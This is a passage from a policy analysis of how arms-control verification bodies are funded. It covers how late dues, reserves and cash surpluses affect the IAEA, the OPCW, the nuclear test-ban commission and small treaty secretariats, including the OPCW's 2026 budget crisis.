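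The agency did not shut down in mid-August, and the General Conference met as usual in September. That month, Carlson and Tilemann wrote of an ongoing financial crisis. Such a deadline is a forecast, and it moves when a large member pays or the agency postpones spending. Governments may also take repeated warnings less seriously because they have seen the agency keep operating after earlier ones.

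The shortage's effect on inspections is harder to establish. Carlson and Tilemann mention the cost of rescheduling some activities and not carrying out others, but they do not name an inspection that the agency cancelled for lack of money. More money would not have closed the largest gap in the agency's work, which is in Iran. Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. The IAEA (2026) reported that it stopped all field inspections in the country in February 2026 because of the war, and that by early June it had resumed them only at the Bushehr power plant. By then it had been unable for a year to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Murphy (2026) reported that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran at the Board to let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The United States was asking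 the agency to do more work, though it was one of the members that Carlson and Tilemann blamed for the agency's lack of cash.

Carlson and Tilemann call the late payments bullying and say they risk giving the two countries undue influence over the agency's programmes. The risk is real, but late payment does not prove that a government wants to influence inspections. The United States pays many organisations late. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the chemical weapons inspectorate is also short of money, largely because of US arrears. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, pointed out a contradiction in US policy in October. The State Department had said that two leading nonproliferation agencies directly advanced US national security, yet Washington was reportedly restricting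 their funding.

Grossi was mild about Washington's behaviour. In August he said that the UN could not work without US contributions. According to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*, he did not find it "illogical" for the United States to withhold or delay payments to an institution whose direction it disliked, though he also said that assessed contributions were an obligation members should honour. In his view the Geneva Group's members privately agreed with much of the US criticism, and none of them was offering to cover the missing money. He was talking about the UN rather than the IAEA, and he was running for UN secretary-general, a post no candidate can win against a US veto. It is therefore difficult to tell how far he would accept the same argument from a government that owed his own agency money.

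Members were badly divided at the September General Conference. They adopted none of their five traditional resolutions, according to Russia's mission in Vienna (RIA Novosti, *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций*, 2026). They did not necessarily reject the budget, but members who cannot agree on routine texts will find it hard to change how they pay for the agency.

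### Building a larger reserve

A bigger working capital fund would help protect the agency against late payment. Under the assumptions in the table, the agency would need a reserve of about 100 days' spending, or €110 million on a budget of €400 million, to cover its spending if the United States and China both paid on 1 November. But members also pay for this reserve. The IAEA reminds them that, under its financial regulations, dues and advances to the fund are both payable within thirty days of the request, or on 1 January if that is later. If members shared the cost of a larger reserve in the usual proportions, the United States and China would owe about 44% of it, and they might pay that late as well.

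Findlay suggested in 2016 that the agency keep unspent money in an emergency fund instead of returning it to members. This would avoid a new bill for members, but little money goes unspent. In 2024 about 1.8% of the €400 million regular budget, or some €7 million, went unused. At that rate, the fund would take about fifteen years to reach €110 million. In 2025 the unused share was 0.2%, which would add less than €1 million. Leftover donations could help, but donors may have restricted how the agency can use them.

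Findlay also asked the United States to find creative ways to pay its full contribution on time, and recommended an endowment. An endowment would produce income that no member could withhold, but replacing just the US and Chinese shares of a €400 million budget would take more than €4 billion at a 4% return. A smaller endowment could still provide cash when contributions are late.

Carlson and Tilemann think the threat of losing their vote has been enough to prevent long defaults by IAEA members. But the threat doesn't stop a member from paying nine or ten months late every year, and that kind of delay put the agency's work at risk in 2026.

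### Future demand from new reactors

Meanwhile, many governments plan to build more reactors. At the UN climate conference in December 2023, 25 states pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, and six more joined a year later. At the September 2026 General Conference, Grossi cited revised estimates that capacity could more than triple by 2060, according to WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026).

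Findlay (2025) gives good reasons to doubt such forecasts. The agency's high projection had capacity reaching 950 gigawatts by 2050, about two and a half times the level at the time. That would require connecting about 25 gigawatts to the grid every year, four or five times the recent rate. The industry exceeded that pace in the mid-1980s, so it is possible, but new plants in the West have often run far over budget. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in the US state of Georgia together cost $35 billion, $17 billion more than planned, and were seven years late. About 30 countries are considering, planning or starting nuclear power programmes, and Findlay expects many of them will never build a plant.

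The safeguards workload depends more on where countries build reactors than on how many they build. Much of the current construction is in nuclear-weapon states, where the agency has fewer duties. China, for example, might triple its capacity without adding much to the inspectors' work. A first reactor in a country without a nuclear industry adds more, because the agency has to set up safeguards there from the beginning.

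Reactor design also affects how much work inspectors have. Several companies want to sell small modular reactors, which they would mass-produce in factories and deliver to the site. Some are smaller versions of ordinary light-water reactors, which inspectors already know how to monitor. Others use new fuels that might offer new ways to divert material, so the agency would have to develop new methods of accounting for that material before the reactors went into service. Older reactors will also add work, because countries will be dismantling many of them and building permanent stores for their spent fuel.

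Findlay did not try to estimate what all this would cost, and says the agency's own staff cannot do so either. This uncertainty makes it hard to ask governments for a larger budget, especially those that remember the "nuclear renaissance" predicted in the early 2000s. But reactors take years to plan and build, so the agency should have some warning of where the work will appear. The cost of developing methods for new designs comes earlier, before anyone can be sure they will be built.

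To meet the demand, he mostly suggests more of what donors already provide, namely voluntary funding, lent experts and joint research. He also mentions a newcomers fund, through which states planning their first reactors would pay in advance towards the cost of their own safeguards. This resembles Mexico's 1995 proposal that inspected states should pay for their own inspections, but governments may accept it more readily because they could include the payment in the cost of a multi-billion-dollar plant. The fund would work best if payments were compulsory. Otherwise, a country could withhold money from the inspectors checking its own reactors, and the countries that most needed inspecting would have the least reason to pay.

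## Chemical weapons inspections: charging possessors and relying on one large payer

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires members that possess chemical weapons to pay for destroying them and to reimburse the OPCW for verifying the destruction. Mexico had proposed in 1995 that inspected states pay for their own IAEA inspections, but IAEA members never agreed to this. All 193 members of the convention share the OPCW's general costs on an adjusted UN scale.

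Article IV of the convention covers the weapons, and Article V covers the plants that made them. Under both, a state repays the full cost of verification on its territory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. Article VI covers ordinary chemical plants that handle substances with possible military uses, and all members share the cost of those inspections.

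South Korea objected at the IAEA that every state benefits from an inspection. That objection is weaker when the inspected country built a banned weapon and has promised to get rid of it. Inspection fees were probably also small compared with the cost of destroying the weapons. The United States had some 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and Vox's *2023 was the year the US finally destroyed all of its chemical* (2023) describes how destroying them took more than 25 years.

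Reimbursement can leave the organisation short of cash, because it has to pay for inspections before it can claim the money back. Suppose inspections in one possessor state cost €500,000 a month, the organisation bills the state every three months, and the state takes six months to pay. Just before the first payment arrives, nine months in, the organisation has spent €4.5 million of its own cash, which is more than half of the OPCW's present reserve.

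### Income that disappears with the weapons

The United States was the last member to finish destroying its declared stockpile. Workers in Kentucky dismantled the final rocket, filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023. By then, almost no possessors were left to charge under the possessor-pays rule. The table shows how members planned to pay for the next two-year budget, according to OPCW (2025).

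| Source of money | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | €80,016,754 | €80,891,911 |
| Reimbursements under Articles IV and V | €247,835 | €187,155 |
| Interest and other income | €79,800 | €85,800 |
| Late dues from 2023, for general spending | €398,135 | €835,958 |
| Late dues from 2023, for special funds | €2,193,000 | none |
| **Total** | **€82,935,524** | **€82,000,824** |

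Reimbursements provide 0.3% of the funding for 2026 and cover less than 1% of the €33.2 million that members budgeted for verification that year. Members expect reimbursements to fall by about a quarter in 2027. Some states were behind on even these small sums, and members strongly urged them to pay immediately.

The organisation's budget did not shrink along with the stockpiles. In 2018, after destroying 96% of their declared stockpiles, members approved a budget of just under €70 million for the following year, according to *Effort to eliminate chemical weapons gets budget amid difficult talks* (2018) in the chemistry magazine C&EN. The 2026 budget is nearly a fifth larger, although inflation probably explains the whole increase. The OPCW still has to inspect chemical plants, and it now also investigates chemical attacks. A charge on possessors cannot pay for that work once they have given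 up their weapons.

### When the possessor is slow or cannot pay

A state that pays for its own disarmament has a good deal of control over how quickly it happens. Japan has to pay to destroy the chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. At a meeting in The Hague on 25 November 2026, the Chinese delegation complained that Japan had missed four deadlines and might miss a fifth in 2027. The delegation, whose account appears in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), also said that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22% from the previous year. Xinhua is China's state news agency, and a budget can fall for reasons other than reluctance. But China can do little about the pace except press Japan to spend more.

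Syria joined the convention in 2013, during its civil war, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons anyway. In the 1990s, the UN had made Iraq pay for its own inspections from oil sales. For Syria, the OPCW instead set up a trust fund that is separate from its regular budget and depends on voluntary contributions.

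After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors search for the chemical weapons he had hidden. At least 360 tons of mustard gas and five tons of ingredients for sarin had gone missing during the original destruction effort, according to Semafor's *US funding freeze impacts Syrian chemical weapons clean-up*. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed that dozens of undeclared weapons had been found, and in August they verified that 42 aerial bombs had been destroyed.

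Donors paid for much of this work, and their support was uneven. Britain had given £3.5 million to the Syria trust fund since Assad's fall, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The United States froze its foreign aid in January 2025, weeks after Assad fell. The freeze disrupted the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation that was helping to recover chemical weapons.

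In November 2025 OPCW members affirmed that the Syria work should rely mainly on voluntary contributions "insofar as sustainable". They also set up a second fund for Syria inside the organisation's accounts and put €438,498 into it. The organisation can spend this money only on Syria but can carry any balance into later years. Members agreed to reconsider in 2026 whether the regular budget should contribute more. They declared that the fund set no precedent, presumably because some of them did not want to pay for the next country's clean-up.

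### Two-year budgets and contested votes

For more than a decade, OPCW members have argued about the size of the budget and what it should pay for. In 2021 Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said that ten years of inflation had reduced the organisation's purchasing power so much that it could not maintain its programmes under zero nominal growth. Members allowed a limited form of zero real growth for 2022 and 2023. They also replaced the annual budget with a two-year one to help the organisation set priorities and plan further ahead. According to The Trench's *OPCW*, 102 states voted for the budget, 12 voted against and 18 abstained.

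The two-year budget provides limited certainty because the Director-General must propose a revised budget for the second year during the first, under a financial regulation cited in OPCW (2024). Members therefore still negotiate every autumn. States also pay their dues annually, so a longer budget does not help bring in cash.

It did let members promise more inspections later. They approved 210 inspections of chemical plants for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India (2025) urged the organisation to carry out all 241, noting that this had been the normal number until a few years earlier. The approved plan for 2026 was therefore about 13% below the earlier norm even before any cash ran short.

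Members can also pass a budget over the objections of major powers. In 2018 they created a team to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, after Russia blocked an earlier joint investigation in the UN Security Council. Voluntary contributions were initially meant to fund the team. When the 2020 budget included money for it, Russia and its allies tried to block the whole budget, which could have left the OPCW without funds. The budget passed by 106 votes to 19, with Russia and China opposed, according to Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje*.

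That vote shifted funding for a politically sensitive investigation from donations to dues that every member owed, including those that had voted no. Majority voting helps an inspectorate because a state under investigation cannot veto the funding. But it doesn't protect against a state that approves the budget and then doesn't pay, as the United States did in 2026.

### How late dues become a surplus

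The OPCW has an unusual source of extra money, which its financial rules misleadingly call a cash surplus. Members have largely stopped using the term in budget decisions. Most of the money comes from dues that arrived too late to be spent in the year they were meant for. The rest is miscellaneous income and money that the organisation had committed but did not need.

The €3.4 million surplus for 2023 shows how slowly this works. Some members paid their 2023 dues in 2024, after the budget year had closed. The organisation reported the resulting surplus in September 2025, with its 2024 accounts. Members decided what to do with it that November, and the organisation could start spending it in 2026, about three years after the dues became payable.

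The ordinary rule is to return a cash surplus to members, as the UN did until it changed its rule in 2026. OPCW members made an exception for the 2023 surplus and divided it as follows.

| Use of the 2023 surplus | Amount |
|---|---|
| Special fund for cybersecurity, business continuity and building security | €1,754,502 |
| General spending in 2027 | €835,958 |
| Special fund for the Syria mission | €438,498 |
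| General spending in 2026 | €398,135 |

The security fund dates from 2018. Members wanted more money for it partly because demonstrators had forced their way into the OPCW's headquarters in December 2021. Special funds suit projects like this because building work rarely finishes by 31 December, and money in these funds stays available from one year to the next. Unspent money in the regular budget goes back into the surplus.

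Members were already counting on the next surplus before they knew its size. They expected late dues from 2024 to cover the whole €875,000 increase in assessed contributions planned for 2027, so that no state's bill would rise. India suggested using the same money to protect the 241 inspections. The surplus may be large enough for both, but late dues are an unreliable basis for a budget. This extra income disappears if members start paying on time, and if a large member stops paying, the organisation loses both that year's cash and the surplus it had hoped to spend later.

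### Payment plans for states in arrears

When members approved the budget in November 2025, 32 of them were in arrears on their dues. The conference asked each to pay at once or propose a payment plan under a 2006 framework. The plans are meant for states that want to pay but have let several years' dues build up. For example, a state that owes €20,000 a year and has €60,000 in arrears could clear its debt in five years by paying €32,000 a year.

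For a poor state, an arrangement like this is more realistic than a demand for the full amount. It also turns a debt that may never be paid into income the organisation can plan for. But most small states' dues are tiny, so persuading two dozen of them to pay could bring in less than a single late instalment from the United States, whose share of the budget is 22%.

A payment plan would help little with a large payer's current dues either, since the OPCW needs most of that money within the year. Its main protection is a working capital fund, which members want to keep at €8 million to €9 million. €8 million would cover about five weeks of spending, more than twice as long as the IAEA's reserve could last. Even so, members noted in November 2025 that the OPCW was relying on the fund too heavily.

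### The cash crisis of 2026

By July 2026 the shortage of money was already affecting inspection plans. The OPCW's independent financial advisers warned of an "unprecedented circumstance" in which the organisation would have to cancel or postpone inspections around the world, as the American weapons experts Andrea Stricker and Gregory Koblentz describe in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, took over as Director-General that July.

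In October she told members that the organisation had received less than 65% of the year's dues, according to Life.ru's *ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн* (2026). She also warned that the reserve was empty. Koblentz told Reuters that the United States had so far paid only about a fifth of its €17 million share.

On Friday 20 November Dallafior wrote to her staff that the problem had become particularly severe because the largest payer, which she did not name, had not paid in full. The following Monday she told the annual conference that a quarter of the €83 million budget was missing and that the organisation had used up its €8 million reserve. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) put the missing dues at about €20 million. Dallafior had instructed every part of the secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December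 and review its plans for 2027. She also warned that operations might stop on 1 January, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

The United States caused most of the shortfall, but other members must have been late too, because the entire US share for the year is less than the missing €20 million. If the United States paid nothing more between October and the conference, the debts were roughly as follows.

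| | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Dues that all members owed for 2026 | €80 million |
| US share | €17 million |
| US payments by October | €3.4 million |
| US dues still unpaid | €13.6 million |
| All unpaid dues on 23 November | €20 million |
| Unpaid dues of other members | €6.4 million |

Some press reports are imprecise about these figures. For example, El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026) describes the whole US share as unpaid and gives it in dollars.

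The OPCW's cash position improved a little that autumn. If less than 65% of dues had arrived by early October and 75% by late November, members paid at least €8 million in between. But €60 million in dues and an €8 million reserve would have covered planned spending only until around 26 October. The OPCW was still operating four weeks later, so it had probably been spending more slowly than planned, for instance by postponing inspections.

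In November Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000, but El Balad reports that both gifts were for specific trust funds, including those for Syria and for training, so the organisation could not use them to cover the shortfall in its general budget. The gifts did not fully protect the Syria work either. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported that Dallafior's pause included deployments to Syria, even though voluntary contributions paid for part of them. A donor can pay for a mission's flights and equipment, but the mission also needs the organisation's own inspectors and support staff, and the regular budget pays for most of them.

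Stricker and Koblentz wrote that without more money, the consequences might include unpaid leave for staff, a hiring freeze and more cancelled inspections. They doubted that other members could make up the difference in time. Reports from the first three days of the conference, which was due to close on 27 November, mention neither a further US payment nor an agreement by other members to cover the gap.

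### Washington's explanation and its critics

The US government did not publicly explain why it had not paid. A State Department spokesperson told reporters by email on 24 November that the department could not comment on specific contributions. According to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026), the spokesperson added that the United States cared about the OPCW carrying out its mission and using its budget efficiently, and would keep supporting both.

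This reply fits the Trump administration's broader complaint that international bodies waste money. Since January 2025 the administration has cut funding for some UN agencies and left many dues unpaid. But the spokesperson did not name any waste at the OPCW, which is independent of the UN. The OPCW had already been losing purchasing power for a decade, and it builds each budget from zero instead of adding to the previous one. That doesn't prove that it spends well, but Washington could have asked for specific savings before the budget passed, and Stricker and Koblentz say that it voted for the budget.

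The US budget calendar could explain some of the delay, as the Congressional Research Service says it did for some earlier late payments to the OPCW. But the new US financial year had begun almost eight weeks before Dallafior's speech. Koblentz writes that Washington had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, and Stricker had reported restrictions on that funding in October. Both accounts suggest a decision by the administration rather than slow paperwork, although neither establishes who made it or why.

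The critics argue mainly that €13.6 million is a very small saving given the US interests at stake. Inspectors finally have access to Syria, where 19 questions about Assad's programme remain open and leftover weapons could reach armed groups. The US also accuses Iran of developing chemical weapons based on drugs such as fentanyl, and suspects China of related research. The OPCW has confirmed that Russia used riot-control agents against Ukrainian soldiers, which the convention forbids in war. It may also need to investigate new allegations from Sudan.

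The argument about Syria is the most convincing, because inspectors there are destroying weapons and the new government might not stay cooperative. Stricker and Koblentz also claim that withholding money makes it easier for Russia to use chemical weapons in Ukraine, but this is harder to show. The OPCW can document an attack, train Ukrainian responders and embarrass the attacker, but Russia continued its attacks while the organisation had money.

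The formal penalty for non-payment gives the United States little reason to pay quickly. If it had no older debts to the OPCW, it owed less than ten months' dues in November, far below the two years' worth at which it would lose its vote. A payment in 2027 might not restore the work that the organisation postponed, because the money would probably go first towards refilling the reserve. Anything left over would join the cash surplus for 2026, which members could not spend until 2029 if the accounts follow the same timetable as before.

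## The nuclear test ban: funding a body whose treaty is not in force

The United States and China also pay late at the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban, and neither has ratified the underlying treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

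The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, based in Vienna, has spent almost thirty years building and running a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear tests, even though the treaty is not in force. It generally calls itself the CTBTO, the initials of the permanent organisation it is meant to become.

### How signatories came to owe dues

The treaty requires its monitoring system to be working on the day it takes effect, so states had to start building it before the last ratification. According to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*, this is why the signatories set up an interim body on 19 November 1996. *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* (Johnson, 1996) reports that delegates suspended the body's first session three days later because they could not agree on a budget, a structure or personnel. The secretariat started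 work the following March.

The resolution that created the commission makes every state that signs the treaty a member and requires it to help meet the commission's costs each year, whether or not it ever ratifies (CTBTO, 2022). Each state's share follows the UN scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership. An AI body could copy this arrangement if it had to start before its treaty took effect.

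Governments treat funding the CTBTO Preparatory Commission as a real obligation. UK Parliament's *Text on the Establishment of a Preparatory Commission* lists the resolution that created the commission as a UK treaty in force since 19 November 1996. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada's assessed contribution to CTBTO Vienna International Centre* (2026) describes the country's annual payment as legally binding and non-discretionary.

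If the treaty ever takes effect, members will keep paying on the same scale and get credit for what they paid the commission. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* states only that the earlier payments will be deducted "in an appropriate way". The credit gives states slightly more reason to pay early, but it is not worth much because it depends on North Korea ratifying the treaty.

### Building the network and replacing it

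The complete network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which the laboratories can analyse. The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna over the commission's own communications system.

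By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Another ten stations were under construction or awaiting certification, and 18 had not got beyond contract negotiations.

Finished stations still cost money every year. In 2025 more than 130 of them needed maintenance or technical support, and the commission sent equipment to 63 countries. It also pays for data links and for the analysts who work out whether a signal came from an explosion or an earthquake. It spent $158.0 million that year, of which $23.5 million came from its Capital Investment Fund and $11.9 million from other multi-year funds. The rest, about $122.5 million, came from the general fund.

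The commission must also replace equipment as it wears out, which it calls recapitalisation. These costs tend to be bunched together. Suppose states build 300 stations over ten years, each station lasts twenty years, and a replacement costs $1 million. Replacements will average $15 million a year, but nothing will be due for the first ten years after construction ends, and $30 million a year will be due for the next ten. A fund that received $15 million every year could cover both periods. If members instead pay only for each year's replacements, their annual bill will jump from nothing to $30 million, probably after the officials who could have saved for it have left.

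The commission has delayed its own wave of replacements by making major equipment last longer. This was sensible for a while, but by 2025 the commission no longer considered it viable to run equipment past its useful life. Some repairs are also difficult. To repair part of HA8, a hydroacoustic station, staff had to learn about the supply of undersea cable and the ships available to lay it.

The regular budget grew from $105 million in 2005 to $113 million in 2009, roughly $120 million in 2016 and $139.3 million in 2025. That increase of about a third in twenty years was less than inflation, even though the network got bigger. The budgets are only roughly comparable because the commission now collects part of its dues in dollars and part in euros, then adds them together as if a euro were worth exactly a dollar. The 2025 total combines $81.5 million and €57.8 million, so it is worth more than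 $139.3 million when a euro is worth more than a dollar.

Filling in the years between those figures gives a total of about $2.5 billion in approved budgets from 2005 to 2025, not counting the first eight years. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service estimated that almost 70% of the budget went to monitoring and the systems that support it. If that share held for all 21 years, members agreed to spend roughly $1.7 billion on the network.

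For 2026 and 2027, members chose zero nominal growth. In May 2026 the European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026) warned of rising "technical debt", meaning overdue upkeep that will cost more later. Members softened the freeze with part of a $26.1 million cash surplus from 2022 and 2023. They gave up their claim to $12.4 million, including $9.9 million for station upkeep and replacement, but kept the other $13.7 million. Like the OPCW's surplus, this income is unreliable, and its size does not depend on the age of the equipment.

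Voluntary contributions provide a small amount of extra funding. The EU has given more than €36 million since 2006, or less than €2 million a year, some of it to support the auxiliary seismic stations that supplement the main network.

### US payments and the refusal to fund inspections

The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The Bush administration also opposed ratification. In August 2001 it decided to keep funding the monitoring network but stop paying for work on on-site inspections, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty. Once the treaty takes effect, inspectors will be able to search the site of a suspected test. Until then, the commission can only prepare for inspections by developing equipment, training inspectors and running exercises.

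The United States could not remove inspections from the budget by itself. Each member owes a percentage of the whole budget, so any amount it subtracted for inspections counted as underpayment. This probably explains some of the US arrears, which The Washington Times (2007) traced back to 2002.

The US objection to inspections doesn't explain most of its funding shortfalls. The inspection division has about 10% of the commission's staff today. If inspections also made up 10% of the budget in 2006, they accounted for about $2.2 million of the $22 million US bill. That year the administration asked for only $14.4 million, and Congress approved it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Funding for CTBTO Lags*. The $7.6 million shortfall was more than three times the estimated US share of inspection costs, and it put at risk the monitoring network that Washington said it wanted.

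By May 2007 the United States owed $38 million and had lost its vote. Under the usual two-year rule, which the treaty also contains, it would have kept its vote until it owed about $44 million, so the commission seems to have applied a stricter rule. The commission warned that it could not finish the network without the US money, and officials feared that other countries would start withholding theirs.

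The United States lost its vote again on 1 January 2008. According to Medalia, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, it regained the vote on 25 February by paying $23.8 million. Congress had appropriated exactly that amount for the year, so the United States might have paid even without the penalty. For the following year, the administration requested $9.9 million, while a Senate committee recommended $31 million.

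In February 2009, a month after Barack Obama took office, the United States cleared its arrears with a payment of $20.5 million. The Arms Control Association's *Obama Shifts U.S. Stance on CTBTO Funding* reported that his first budget request included $26 million for the commission, the first request since the Clinton administration to cover a full year's dues. But diplomats in Vienna pointed out that the money would cover only the 2009 bill, so the United States would still be paying a year late, as it did elsewhere.

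The U.S. refusal to fund inspections slowed preparations less than it might have, because other members kept paying. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2010) describes a large exercise that the commission held in Kazakhstan in 2008 and a simulated inspection in Jordan in 2010. The U.S. government then reversed its position. When the draft budget for 2012 contained no regular funding for two preparatory exercises or for a second large one planned for 2014, it said it was "frankly disappointed" and argued that inspection work was a core activity that the regular budget should pay for, without taking money from monitoring.

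The 2014 exercise went ahead in Jordan. The next large one was due in Namibia in October and November 2026, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025). The twelve years between the two exercises is a long gap for a team that may have to deploy at short notice.

### Who has paid for 2025 and 2026

Collection worsened sharply in 2025. By the end of 2024, the commission had received 95.4% of that year's dollar dues and 93.4% of its euro dues. By the end of 2025, it had received 84.3% and 83.5% of that year's dues, leaving about $22 million unpaid at the budget's exchange rate. The US share, at about 22%, would be around $31 million. That is more than the total shortfall, so the United States must have paid at least a quarter of its bill. It probably still owed most of the unpaid amount.

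The nine states keeping the treaty from entering into force differ greatly in how they pay their assessed contributions. The table uses CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025), as of 31 December, and *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026), as of 23 August.

| State | Position on the treaty | 2025 dues at year's end | 2026 dues by 23 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed only | Part | None |
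| China | Signed only | All | Part |
| Russia | Revoked its ratification | All | Part |
| Egypt | Signed only | All | All |
| Israel | Signed only | All | All |
| Iran | Signed only | None | None |
| India, Pakistan, North Korea | Not signed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

China and Russia did not pay promptly in 2025 either. On 26 October the CTBTO listed neither as having paid anything, and by 7 December China had still not paid in full. The commission therefore operated for most of the year with nothing from two major contributors and only part of the US contribution.

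By August 2026, 95 states had paid in full and 27 in part. The United States had paid nothing towards that year's bill, although it usually pays later than August. In June the *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session* (European Union, 2026) asked the secretariat to keep members informed of its contingency plans. Members had sent back the secretariat's budget update for 2027 and asked for a new version, which the secretariat presented in July and the EU supported.

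### Why states pay, and whether they pay for the data

The legal obligation explains much of the routine payment. To a finance ministry, dues to the commission look like dues to any other international body, and most states' bills are small. Paying also lets a government support the test ban without the political consequences of ratifying the treaty. This may be partly why Egypt and Israel pay in full, but neither the obligation nor support for the ban explains why the same government pays in some years and not in others.

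Supporters of the treaty often point to the data, since signatories can use the readings from every station and the data centre's analysis of them. The commission's head, Robert Floyd, said in October 2025 that the network had detected all six declared nuclear tests of this century. Members also get training and equipment, and some use the data for tsunami warnings. Even countries with excellent intelligence benefit. Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, told senators in 2009 that the network helped the United States detect very small tests better than it could alone.

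The network might, however, miss very small explosions, as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) acknowledges, so Floyd's claim that it would detect any test explosion anywhere goes too far. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small test in June 2020, but data from the commission and other seismic networks was inconclusive. An on-site inspection could help settle a case like this, but the commission cannot carry one out until the treaty takes effect. The network is therefore least useful to the United States, its largest payer, in the kind of dispute the country now cares about most.

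The best evidence that states pay for data is the United States' decision in 2001 to keep funding the part of the commission that produced readings and stop funding the rest. A Senate staffer told the Arms Control Association at the time that staying involved in the monitoring network was clearly in the national interest.

But the United States then underpaid for monitoring as well, even in the year the network detected North Korea's first nuclear test. US payments recovered in 2009 under a president who supported the treaty, though the network was much the same. In 2025, the United States again failed to pay in full, although the network was more complete and suspicion of Chinese and Russian testing was growing. Over these years, US payments followed the administration's attitude to the treaty and to international bodies more closely than they followed the value of the data.

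Smaller states don't fit the explanation well either. Many lack the staff to make much use of seismic readings, and the commission is still helping members set up national centres to analyse them. Yet Monaco and San Marino paid in full in both years. In 2025 the commission signed tsunami warning agreements with Cuba and Peru. Peru had paid only part of its 2025 dues but paid in full for 2026 by August, while Cuba had paid nothing for either year. The new benefit did not lead both countries to pay, but two cases prove little, and Cuba may have trouble finding or transferring the money.

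The main weakness in the explanation is that access to the data depends on signing the treaty, not on paying for the network. A state in arrears loses its vote but can still use the other signatories' readings. The data gives members a reason to want the network, but each still has a reason to let the others pay for it.

The commission could try to solve this by cutting off data to states that do not pay, but those states could then stop sending readings from their own territory. The United States hosts more of the network's facilities than any other country. In 2016 Lassina Zerbo, who then headed the commission, argued for continued US funding by warning of how other host countries might respond if Washington withheld its money, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016).

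## Small treaty secretariats and the United Nations cash crisis

The CTBTO Preparatory Commission spends about $158 million a year, so one large member's late payment can leave a gap of tens of millions. Late payments can leave much smaller budgets short too. The Biological Weapons Convention's 2017 budget was just $1.1 million, and by March there was only enough money to extend staff contracts to the end of April.

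The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975, bans such weapons but has no inspectors. Its only permanent staff work in an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which organises members' meetings and collects the reports they exchange. Members created the unit in 2006 with three posts and added a fourth for 2023 to 2027, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

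Several other disarmament treaties are just as small. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, had a support unit of two people in 2016. The Arms Control Association's *As 2020 Dawns, Disarmament Treaties Face Financial Hardship* put the annual cost of the Convention on Cluster Munitions at roughly $700,000, including its yearly conference. The figure for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons between countries, was about $1.1 million.

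The Arms Trade Treaty is more independent of the United Nations, but UN staff handle the money for the other three and for the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. None of these four treaties receives money from the UN regular budget. According to *Financial Matters*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), members and other states that attend the meetings share the costs on an adjusted UN scale. A country at the minimum rate owed the Biological Weapons Convention about $11 for 2017, and the bank fee for sending that amount may be higher than the payment itself.

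### Why a few hundred thousand dollars stopped the work

On 21 March 2017, the ambassadors of Russia, Britain and the United States wrote to the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention, asking them to pay immediately. The ambassadors were worried about the staff contracts and the annual meeting in December. The meeting could go ahead only if the money arrived beforehand, and members would have to decide three months in advance whether to hold it.

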